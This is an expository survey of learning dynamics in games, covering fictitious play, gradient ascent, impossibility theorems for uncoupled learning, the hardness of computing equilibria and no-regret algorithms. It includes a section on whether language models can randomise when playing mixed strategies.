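In general-sum games, each agent's average behaviour can also match a mixed equilibrium even when their joint behaviour does not. Suppose both robots at the crossing use fictitious play, start by yielding, and yield when indifferent. They see the same history, so they always act alike, and they soon repeat a pattern of yielding twice and going once. Each correctly estimates that the other yields two-thirds of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. But they collide a third of the time instead of a ninth, and each gets an average payoff of 4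 instead of 14/3.

Gradient ascent at the crossing ends differently. Suppose A starts by yielding with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.69, and h is again 0.05. A's slope is 2 − 3q, where q is B's probability of yielding, and B's slope has the same form. The gap between the two probabilities widens by 15% per step. After 30 steps, A yields 99.8% of the time and B yields 34% of the time, and about seven steps later B always goes. The initial difference of one percentage point determines which robot ends up always yielding. If the two probabilities had started exactly equal, both would have moved to 2/3.

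### Which mixed equilibria can separate agents learn?

So and Ma explain why matching pennies produces circles and the crossing a split. Their analysis starts from a matrix J, which records how each agent's slope changes when any agent's probabilities change. For the two games it is

J(pennies) = [0, 4; −4, 0]    J(crossing) = [0, −3; −3, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The diagonal is zero because an agent's payoff is a straight line in its own probabilities, so changing them does not change its slope. This is the indifference problem in another form.

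The eigenvalues of J determine whether small deviations grow or shrink. Because J has a zero diagonal, its eigenvalues add up to zero, so if deviations shrink in one direction, they must grow in another. At the crossing, for example, the eigenvalues are 3 and −3. Deviations avoid growing only if every eigenvalue is purely imaginary, which corresponds to circling around the equilibrium. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues are 4i and −4i. With two agents and two actions each, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary only if one agent wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid a match.

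Agents need not follow the steepest slope, and opaque agents do not know how the others learn. So and Ma therefore call an equilibrium *uniformly stable* if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary for every block-diagonal matrix H with one positive-definite block per agent. Each such H represents one combination of ways in which the agents might each move towards a higher payoff.

By their main theorem, if all strategies around a mixed equilibrium meet this condition, the equilibrium is Pareto optimal among nearby strategies, so no small joint change would make every agent better off. The comparison leaves out any part of an agent's payoff that the agent's own choice cannot affect. Suppose each player of matching pennies also received 3 whenever the other showed heads. Neither player can influence its own bonus, so both would learn exactly as before. The equilibrium would still count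 as optimal in So and Ma's sense, although both players would do better by showing heads together, which would give them 4 and 2 instead of an average of 1.5 each.

Uniform stability alone produces circling, so convergence needs something more. So and Ma study agents that move a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best response in each round:

x(t) = (1 − η) · x(t − 1) + η · Φ(x(t − 1))

In the standard case, Φ is the logit formula of quantal response equilibrium, with λ = 1/β. A smaller β reduces the smoothing and moves the resting point closer to the Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with β = 0.1, each round multiplies a small squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − η)² + η²/β². This factor is 0.99 when η = 0.01, so the players spiral inwards, and 1.15 when η = 0.05, so they spiral outwards.

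So and Ma prove that agents can always learn an equilibrium with a small enough η if they start near it and the strategies around it are uniformly stable. But η has to shrink with the square of β, which makes precise learning slow. After T rounds, the most an agent could still gain by deviating is of the order of 1/√T, so cutting that gain to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many rounds. If the equilibrium itself is not uniformly stable, some smoothed rules fail however slowly the agents learn. At the crossing, no value of η keeps two separate robots at the mixed equilibrium once β is small.

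A weaker requirement gives a different answer for the same game. Du (2026), in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, studies symmetric two-player games in which both players come from one population, or equivalently share one policy. An equilibrium is learnable in this sense if at least one adjustment rule leads back to it after a small disturbance without ever moving towards a lower expected payoff. The test is the equilibrium's index:

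index = (−1)^(m − 1) · sign(det A)

Here m is the number of actions that the equilibrium uses, and A is the payoff table for those actions, with a constant added to make every payoff positive. Earlier work had shown that a learnable equilibrium must have index +1 in almost all games. Du proves the converse for almost all symmetric two-player games. The indices of all the equilibria add up to +1, so the test rules out roughly half of them.

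Adding 1 to each payoff at the crossing gives rows of (7, 3) and (8, 1), with a determinant of −17. Because the determinant is negative and the mixed equilibrium uses two actions, its index is +1 and it is learnable. This agrees with the gradient calculation, in which two robots with identical probabilities moved to 2/3. Training both robots with one shared network can lead to the mixed equilibrium and its collisions, while training two separate networks moves them towards a pure equilibrium.

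"Learnable" is a weaker claim here than it sounds, because Du's proof constructs a suitable rule for each game, and nothing guarantees that a standard training method behaves like that rule. Both results are consistent with the theorem that no simple uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

### Do language models randomise?

A language model can read the rules of a game and reason about them, so it might calculate the equilibrium instead of learning it, then draw an action from it. Researchers have tested both steps.

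The calculation is much less reliable for unfamiliar games than for textbook ones. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model random zero-sum games as bare tables of numbers and counted the best of its four attempts at each. The model solved well-known textbook games perfectly, but it came close to an equilibrium in only 34% of the random games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Giving every action equal probability would have succeeded in 18%, 4% and 4% respectively. Training the model on solved games with two or three actions raised its success rate with five actions to 61%.

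Drawing from known probabilities is a separate difficulty. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. All eight models switched abruptly from "0" to "1" as the stated probability passed one-half. Raising Gemini's temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, had almost no effect. In a version of matching pennies, the models calculated the right mixture but failed to play it.

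Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make this worse. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more games per hundred than it won, while the version Meta had tuned to follow instructions lost 50 more than it won. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models also did worse than base models in every model family they could compare, and that the gap widened with each stage of post-training. The tuned models could still accurately describe the distributions they were asked to sample from.

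The most detailed test, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), covers six recent models. In its version of matching pennies, Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's prize for matching on one action, Top, is k times a base amount. Raising k should leave Row's probability of Top at one-half and lower Column's probability of the matching action to 1/k, just as raising A's reward at the crossing changes only B's probability. Each model made thousands of one-off choices, and Foster varied the actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt.

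When the models reasoned before answering, they responded to their own prize instead. As Row with k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. Foster read a sample of the replies. In all of those from two models, the reasoning included the equilibrium mixture and then an argument for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that the equilibrium was a coin flip, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

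With k = 2, the models nearly always chose whichever action came first in the prompt, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Because the order varied, the models appeared to choose each action half the time, which matches the even split in equilibrium. This is purification by accident, because the two actions would seem equally likely to an opponent that could not see the prompt, although an opponent that could guess the order would win almost every time.

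When a model can see its own past choices, it picks each action about as often as it should, but its choices are still predictable. Foster asked six models for ten 50/50 choices in a row, with the earlier ones visible. Five of them switched actions between 80% and 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while fair coin flips would produce about 12 such sequences. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the same habit in models that played 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. Three larger models came close to the equilibrium frequencies by alternating, and in some runs one player won every round even though both matched those frequencies exactly.

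Giving models a source of randomness solves much of the problem. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. The string need not be perfectly random, because adding many mildly biased characters evens out their biases. Two models that reason at length came close to the accuracy of a pseudo-random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten strong pattern-seeking bots, a model using this method kept its average score near zero, but the same model lost when merely told to choose at random.

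Foster gave the models a random-number tool instead. The table shows how far, in percentage points, their choices were from nine stated probabilities, and how often they used the tool in the game when k was 4 or 8.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Use of the tool in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (k = 8 only) |
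| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

Even perfect randomising would show an error of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, because the samples were finite. With the tool, all six could therefore carry out a mixture that someone else had specified. In the game, they had to decide for themselves whether to randomise and with what probabilities. Haiku and Luna did this well enough that Foster could not detect a profitable response. Against each of the other four, an opponent that had studied half of the model's replies earned about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff on the other half. Nemotron used the tool almost every time, but chose the wrong probabilities when it played as Column.

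Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, isolated this decision in a game where two players each choose the order in which to race seven horses. A uniformly random order is an equilibrium. The program offered each model a random horse in every round. Weaker models ignored the offer regardless of the prompt. Stronger models often accepted it against strong opponents once the prompt stated that random play was an equilibrium, but they went back to exploiting patterns against weak opponents. Exploiting patterns is sensible while the opponent stays predictable, though it makes the stronger model predictable too.

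Keeping a policy opaque gives limited protection against this kind of exploitation when many agents run on the same commercial model. Foster points out that an opponent could learn how the model tends to behave in one deployment and use that against other deployments with similar prompts.

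## Is there a learning rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium?

Every rule described so far fails in some game. Fictitious play never settles in Shapley's example, and gradient ascent spirals away from the equilibrium of matching pennies. Researchers spent decades looking for a rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and several theorems help explain why they found no practical one. The theorem most relevant to opaque agents concerns hidden payoffs.

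### Hidden payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, considered agents that adjust their strategies continuously. Agent i's strategy changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i)

where x contains the current mixed strategies of all the agents and u_i is agent i's own payoff function. The rule is uncoupled because F_i does not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. It need not be sensible, since an agent may even move towards lower payoffs. The agents also see each other's exact mixed strategies, which opaque agents can only estimate.

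The theorem covers families of games in which each game has a single Nash equilibrium, so the agents never have to choose between equilibria. A rule is Nash-convergent for a family if, in every game in the family, it leads to the equilibrium from every starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell also assume that F_i has continuous derivatives and that small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially. They present a game and show that no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for a family that contains it and all games whose payoffs differ from its payoffs by less than some margin, however small that margin is.

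Their finite example has three agents, A, B and C, who each show heads or tails. A wants to differ from B, B from C, and C from A. An agent that differs earns 1 if it showed tails and a private prize close to 1 if it showed heads; otherwise it earns nothing. When all three prizes are exactly 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to show heads half the time.

Now suppose that C's prize rises to 1.1. In equilibrium C must be indifferent between heads and tails, so A's probability of heads, x, must satisfy

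1.1(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524

B and C still show heads half the time. A's equilibrium strategy has therefore changed, even though A's payoffs are the same as before and A has no access to C's.

In this second game, A must stay still when it shows heads 52.4% of the time and the others show heads half the time. A's rule has the same inputs in the original game, so A must stay still there too. Changing C's prize gives the same result for every nearby value of x. So in the original game, A does not react to its own small deviations while the others are at one-half, which means the derivative of F_A with respect to A's own strategy is zero there.

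The same holds for B and C. The Jacobian, which plays the role of So and Ma's matrix J for any learning rule, therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues again add up to zero. Every deviation dies out only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, which is impossible when they add up to zero. No uncoupled rule of this kind can therefore make the equilibrium stable.

Gradient ascent illustrates the problem. A's slope is −2 times B's deviation from one-half, and the other slopes have the same form, so the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. If all three agents deviate by the same amount in the same direction, they return to equilibrium, but any difference between their deviations grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. For gradient ascent, the zeros on the matrix's diagonal follow from the indifference problem. Hart and Mas-Colell derive them from hidden payoffs,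 so their argument also applies to rules that don't use gradients.

A second example in the paper has two agents who each choose a point in a disc, so three agents are not essential. Hart and Mas-Colell also point out that an agent that knows its own payoffs and the others' strategies can tell whether it is playing a best response, but this information is not enough to guarantee that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

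### The cost of calculating an equilibrium

Agents that revealed their payoffs could try to calculate an equilibrium together. Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists, but finding it may take too long.

A puzzle about a building shows why. The building has 2^100 numbered rooms joined by one-way doors, and each room has at most one door in and one door out. A short program lists the doors of any room. The starting room has a door out but no door in. A walk from there can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need an extra door in. The walk must therefore end in a room with no door out, but it may be extremely long. At a billion rooms per second, visiting every room would take about 40 trillion years.

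PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into puzzles of this kind. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, and Chen and Deng showed in 2006 that this is true even with two players. No one knows an efficient method for solving every problem in PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These results are about the hardest games, and linear programming can still quickly solve any two-player zero-sum game.

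The computational hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium also limits learning, because a computer could simulate the learning agents. If a learning rule took little computation and quickly reached equilibrium in every game, simulating it would be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria. The computer scientist Kamal Jain made the same point about markets, arguing that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't.

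An approximate equilibrium can be somewhat easier to find than an exact one. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) summarise the known results for two players with N actions each. If the approximation error ε is fixed, an existing algorithm runs in roughly N^(log N) time, which is slower than any polynomial method but much faster than an exponential one. If ε must shrink as 1/N, the problem is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium.

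### How much the agents must reveal

Hardness results of this kind depend on the unproven assumption that PPAD has no efficient algorithm. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved limits that do not. They supposed that each player knows only its own payoffs but has unlimited computing power, and asked how many bits the players must exchange to find an ε-equilibrium. For some fixed ε, the answers are:

- with two players and N actions each, at least N^c bits, for some constant c > 0
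- with n players and two actions each, at least 2^(cn) bits, again for some c > 0.

Each round of play is a kind of message, since an agent's action can reveal something about its payoffs. An earlier result showed that the number of rounds an uncoupled rule needs equals the number of bits the agents must communicate, up to a logarithmic factor. The limits on communication therefore apply to learning too, including rules that randomise and remember the whole past. With many agents, the exponential limit holds even if a small fraction of them may play anything.

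The proof encodes in the payoffs a puzzle like the one about the building, in which the players can find the next room only by combining what they know. It converts the path into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points, where f(x) ≈ x, all correspond to ends of paths. In a simplified version of the resulting game, the first player picks a point x and gets a higher payoff when x is closer to the second player's point y, while the second player gets a higher payoff when y is closer to f(x). In equilibrium x ≈ y ≈ f(x), so the players have found an end. Neither player can compute f alone, so the full version adds payoffs that give them an incentive to announce what they know about the path.

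With two players, one could send the other its whole payoff table, which has N² entries, so the theorem rules out only methods that need exponentially less communication than that. The table grows exponentially with the number of players, but if the payoffs have a short description, for example because they depend only on how many agents take each action, the agents could exchange that description and the exponential limit would not apply. They would still have to calculate an equilibrium from it, which Babichenko and Rubinstein note is PPAD-hard for some many-player games with short descriptions.

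### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Hidden payoffs and limited computation are not the only obstacles. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allowed the agents to know every payoff and to compute anything. They required only that the next combination of mixed strategies depend continuously on the current one, without randomness or memory of earlier play. Even so, they found a game in which no such rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria. The version published a year later, *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

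| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria: Top-Left, Top-Right, Middle-Right, Middle-Centre, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Left. Each shares a row or column with the next, and the last with the first. One player can shift gradually from each cell to the next without losing anything. The mixtures along the way are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a six-sided loop.

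The set of all strategy combinations is a solid shape with no hole. A continuous learning rule that drew every starting point steadily towards the loop of equilibria would, in effect, shrink this shape onto a ring without tearing it. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its own rim while the rim stays in place. Under any continuous rule, therefore, either some starting points lead elsewhere or some equilibria are unstable, meaning that agents who start near them can move away.

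The game depends on a series of exact ties, which a small random change to the payoffs would break. Milionis and colleagues therefore also studied approximate equilibria. They found a range of similar games in which no rule converges to the set of ε-equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### Convergent rules that nobody can compute

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue that this theorem does not settle the question, although two of them helped to prove it. Besides the ties, they object to its definition of convergence, which requires steady progress towards a connected set of equilibria as a whole. If reaching any one equilibrium is enough, then picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it from any starting point is a trivial rule that works in every game. At the crossing, both robots could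 always shift towards the equilibrium in which A goes and B yields.

However, someone must find the equilibrium before the rule can be used. Biggar and colleagues prove that a single step of the rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself. The direction of a step defines a line through the space of strategies, and the equilibrium lies on that line. They also give an efficient way to find any equilibrium on a given line. If a step could be computed efficiently, one step would therefore be enough to find the equilibrium, and every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm.

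They describe a more elaborate rule that divides the strategy space among all the equilibria, so that different starting points lead to different ones. It works in every game without ties. But an efficient version would reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and could be used to efficiently solve the large class of problems known as NP, which most researchers believe is impossible.

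These results led Biggar and colleagues to their Impossibility Conjecture: if every game has a convergent rule whose steps can be computed efficiently, then every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm. The conjecture does not follow directly from the hardness of finding equilibria, because such a rule could still need exponentially many steps.

As a step towards proving the conjecture, they showed that an efficient convergent rule cannot have an efficient measure of progress, a number that moves in the same direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. The proof assumes that PPAD is larger than a related class called CLS, as most researchers believe.

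They also showed why a full proof may be difficult. Their arguments about specific rules work by querying the rule at a few points and extracting an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can answer any modest number of queries with tiny steps that the questioner could have computed without help, then extend those answers to a rule that does converge. A proof of the conjecture would probably need to analyze how the rule computes its steps.

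Biggar and colleagues left the conjecture open in February 2026. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, November 2026) reviews work on uncoupled learning but does not discuss the conjecture or mention a proof or disproof of it. Biggar and colleagues stop treating Nash equilibrium as the default prediction and instead study where a standard learning process leads.

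### Rules with extra memory

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that a learning rule keeps track of only the agent's strategy. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2023) study rules that also track other variables, such as a running average of past payoffs. An agent can compare its current payoffs with that average to see whether they are rising or falling, and respond to that trend.

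In the three-agent game, suppose each agent responds to

slope + γ × (rate of change of the slope)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary gradient ascent, and differences between the agents grow by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time. With γ = 1/2 and an accurate estimate of the rate of change, they shrink by the same factor. No agent needs to know the others' payoffs. The theorem does not apply because the Jacobian now has extra rows for the memory variables. A running average always moves towards the current value, so those rows can have negative diagonal entries.

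Toonsi and Shamma proved that for each isolated equilibrium in which every agent plays all its actions with positive probability, there is a learning rule that reaches it, provided that payoffs are sums of interactions between pairs of agents. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) extended this result to general finite games, under a condition that almost all games satisfy, and to agents that see only the payoffs they receive. However, the agents must start close to the equilibrium, and the right settings for the rule depend on the game. The proof does not explain how agents that do not know each other's payoffs would find those settings.

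No single choice of settings works in every game. In the three-agent game with γ = 1/2, dividing A's payoffs by ten makes deviations grow again, although A's preferences and the equilibrium are unchanged. The 2023 paper proves that rescaling one agent's payoffs can make any linear rule of this type fail. The 2026 paper constructs two games in which four agents have the same payoff tables but different partners. In one, the agents depend on each other in a ring, and in the other, they form two pairs. Under mild assumptions, no rule with extra memory can make the mixed equilibria of both games stable.

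Some equilibria can be maintained only by learning rules that would work poorly in most other settings. The crossing's mixed equilibrium is an example, because it meets a condition in the 2023 paper under which only internally unstable rules can keep agents there. A robot with such a rule might never settle on its better action, even if the other robot's behaviour stopped changing.

### Random search

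Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that agents that experiment at random can also be sure to reach a pure equilibrium whenever the game has one, and they need to remember only the last two rounds. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random.

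At the crossing, the robots act randomly until the same robot goes and the other yields twice in a row. They then repeat those actions forever. Reaching this point takes ten crossings on average. The method scales badly. With twenty agents that have two actions each and only one pure equilibrium, it takes roughly a trillion rounds.

Foster and Young developed a similar approach for mixed equilibria, called hypothesis testing. Each agent assumes that the others play some fixed mixed strategies and plays close to a best response to them. From time to time, it compares a sample of their actions with its assumption, and if the two differ too much, it draws a new assumption at random. Agents soon reject wrong assumptions but rarely reject ones that are nearly right, and agents whose assumptions are nearly right are close to equilibrium. Over a long period, they therefore spend most of their time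 near an equilibrium.

Players who use hypothesis testing do not stay near equilibrium permanently, because a random sample will occasionally contradict even a correct assumption. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that play leaves the neighbourhood of equilibrium infinitely often, so hypothesis testing is consistent with their 2003 theorem.

In regret testing, a later method by Foster and Young, agents do not need to see each other's actions. Each agent keeps a mixed strategy for many rounds and occasionally tries another action. If another action gives a noticeably higher average payoff than the current strategy, the agent draws a new strategy at random. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) lists regret testing among the few rules that use only an agent's own actions and payoffs.

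This approach suits opaque agents in principle, but it relies on luck. Suppose ten agents have two actions each, and every agent must draw a probability from the right tenth of its range. Only one joint draw in ten billion would succeed, and each draw takes many rounds to test. Babichenko and Rubinstein describe every known uncoupled rule that converges to approximate equilibria as an exhaustive search of this kind. Their exponential limit means that, with many agents, any uncoupled rule will take a very long time in some games.

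### Narrower classes of games

Many practical systems need a learning rule for only one kind of game. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games solvable by repeatedly eliminating inferior actions.

Zero-sum games avoid the hidden-payoff problem because each player's payoffs determine the other's. If the second player's prize in matching pennies changes, the first player's loss changes with it, so the first player has the information it needs. But at the crossing, A's reward for going alone can rise from 7 to 8 without changing B's payoffs.

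The guarantee holds only if the game belongs to the class. Two delivery robots from one company might share a payoff, which would make their game a potential game. If they belonged to competing companies, neither robot could determine with certainty what kind of game it was in.

The theorems also don't show how often learning fails in practice, because a single game where it fails is enough to disprove a guarantee over all games. At the crossing, two separate gradient learners nearly always reach a pure equilibrium, so it is an easy case if any equilibrium is acceptable. But Milionis and colleagues cite simulations by Sanders and colleagues (2018) suggesting that chaotic learning is typical in complicated games, so failures need not be rare.

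## What do agents reach if each keeps its own regret low?

No practical rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Coarse correlated equilibrium is an easier target, and agents reach it in any finite game if each keeps its own regret low. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight:

average regret = (1/T) · [max_a Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t)]

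Here T is the number of rounds, a_t is the agent's action in round t, and u_t(a) is the payoff the agent would have received from action a in that round, given the other agents' actions.

Deterministic rules cannot guarantee low regret. Hartline considers a case where the action the rule is about to take always earns 0 and every other action earns 1. The rule earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half of the rounds. Fictitious play is deterministic, and the two robots that used it at the crossing averaged 4 each. Always yielding would have averaged 14/3, so their average regret stayed at about 2/3 however long they played.

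### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, gives each of K actions a starting weight of 1. In every round the agent picks each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, then updates all the weights:

p_t(a) = w_t(a) / Σ_a′ w_t(a′)

w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) · exp(η · u_t(a))

The step size η sets how fast the agent reacts. At the crossing, suppose robot A divides all payoffs by 7, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and uses η = 0.7. If B goes in the first round, yielding earns A 2 and going would earn 0, so A's probability of yielding rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If B yields in the second round, going earns 1 more than yielding, and the probability falls to 0.525.

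A short proof shows why regret stays low. Each round multiplies the total weight by the average of exp(η · u) under the agent's own probabilities. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) says that this average is at most exp(η · m + η²/8), where m is the agent's expected payoff in that round. The final total weight is also at least the weight of the best action. Taking logarithms and combining the two facts gives

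η · (best action's total) − ln K ≤ η · (agent's expected total) + η²T/8

Dividing by ηT shows that average regret is at most ln K/(ηT) + η/8. The best choice, η = √(8 ln K/T), makes this

average regret ≤ √(ln K / (2T))

With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the average regret is at most about 0.011. Hartline's simpler bound, 2√(ln K/T), gives 0.030 for the same case. With 1,000 actions instead of 10, the sharper bound rises only to 0.019. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

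The proof doesn't depend on where the payoffs come from. The other agents may be neural networks, may be learning, or may be trying to exploit the agent, as long as they act without seeing its current random draw. The proof therefore applies even when their policies are opaque. Robot A needs only its own payoff table and a record of whether B yielded.

An agent that sees only the payoff it received can estimate what the other actions would have earned. In the version Hartline describes, the agent divides the payoff by the probability of the action it took and enters zero for all other actions. An action with probability 0.1 that earns 0.6 counts as 6, which makes up on average for the nine times in ten when the agent doesn't try it. The agent must also keep exploring so that no probability gets too small. This slows learning. The best regret bound Hartline cites for such a rule is about 0.13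 in the case above, roughly twelve times the bound for an agent that sees every payoff.

### Regret matching

In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced, an agent tracks its regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the agent actually did. It then picks actions with probabilities proportional to their regrets, ignoring negative ones. If three actions have regrets of 30, 10 and −20, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) studies a version in which an agent with no positive regrets repeats one fixed action.

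The rule has no step size to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change how it chooses actions. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which poker programs use, applies the rule at each decision point of a longer game.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Let q(a, b) be the share of rounds in which A chose a and B chose b. For any fixed action a′,

Σ_a Σ_b q(a, b) · [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] = (1/T) Σ_t [u(a′, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)] ≤ A's average regret

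A mediator could draw a past round at random and recommend to each agent the action it took in that round. The left side is what A would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing a′. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, no agent can gain more than ε this way, so the history of play is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

The proof for correlated equilibrium replaces the single action a′ with a rule f that swaps each action a for f(a). The gain from the best such rule is the agent's swap regret. If every agent's average swap regret is at most ε, no agent can gain more than ε by departing from its recommendations, as *The concentration game* (2026) also states.

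In the worked case, ten-action agents that all use multiplicative weights therefore each have an expected regret of at most 0.011 after 10,000 rounds. Luck in the random draws can add to any one agent's regret, but with 95% probability it adds no more than about 0.012.

The equilibrium conditions limit what low-regret robots can do at the crossing. With zero regret, the robots collide at no more than one crossing in five, and their combined payoff averages between 7.2 and 10.5, compared with 12 if both always yielded. Zero regret does not determine where in that range the average falls.

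Low regret guarantees a stronger result in two-player zero-sum games. The two agents' average strategies over all rounds form an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of at most the sum of their regrets. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) stress in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that this result does not generally hold in other games.

### Faster rates when all agents use suitable rules

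Against arbitrary payoffs, total regret of the order of √T is unavoidable. But when all agents learn gradually, each one's payoffs also change gradually, so the last round is a good forecast of the next. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses this forecast by counting the latest payoffs twice:

p_{t+1}(a) ∝ exp(η · [u_1(a) + … + u_t(a) + u_t(a)])

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers reduced the total regret of agents that all use such rules from the order of T^(1/4) to log T. In August 2026, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar removed the dependence on T in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, using a forecast built from several layers of moving averages. One difficulty, they explain, was that earlier methods could keep the agents' combined regret constant even when one agent had large positive regret, because another's negative regret could offset it.

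With fixed step sizes, the constant in the regret bound can grow exponentially with the numbers of agents and actions. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoid this by shrinking an agent's step size as its regret moves away from zero in either direction, including when the agent is doing unusually well. This keeps total regret below 5120√n · log d for n agents with at most d actions each.

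If total regret stays constant, playing ten times as many rounds cuts average regret to a tenth, whereas the ordinary bound for multiplicative weights falls only to about a third. But the proven constant is large, about 16,700 for two agents and ten actions, so the ordinary bound is lower for the first 240 million rounds. Actual regret may be far smaller than either bound.

The proofs of fast rates again make an assumption about the other agents, that they all use the same rule. An agent cannot check this when the others' policies are opaque. If the others behave differently, an agent using Ha and Luo's rule still keeps its total regret at the order of √T.

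Most of these rules also require the range of possible payoffs in advance. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, February 2026) removes this requirement. Its agents adjust their step sizes to the payoffs they observe, and rescaling all the payoffs leaves their strategies unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games, average play approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. In general-sum games, joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium at a rate of (log T)/T. The main zero-sum rule uses information about how the opponent's payoffs have varied, which opaque agents would have to share. The paper also gives a version without that communication.

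### Does current play settle too?

These results concern averages over the whole history. In two-player zero-sum games, current play under ordinary multiplicative weights moves away from a mixed equilibrium, much as gradient ascent does in matching pennies. With optimism, play moves toward the equilibrium instead. In the earlier gradient example with h = 0.05, each step raised the squared distance from equilibrium by 4%. If each player instead uses twice its latest slope minus the one before, the squared distance soon falls by about 4% per step.

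Optimistic multiplicative weights also converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, but it can be extremely slow. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) showed that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which current play is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. They attribute this to the rule's long memory. If an action's total payoff has fallen far behind, the agent won't play it often again until it has made up the whole deficit. Optimistic gradient steps don't have this problem, and the most an opponent could gain against current play after T rounds shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

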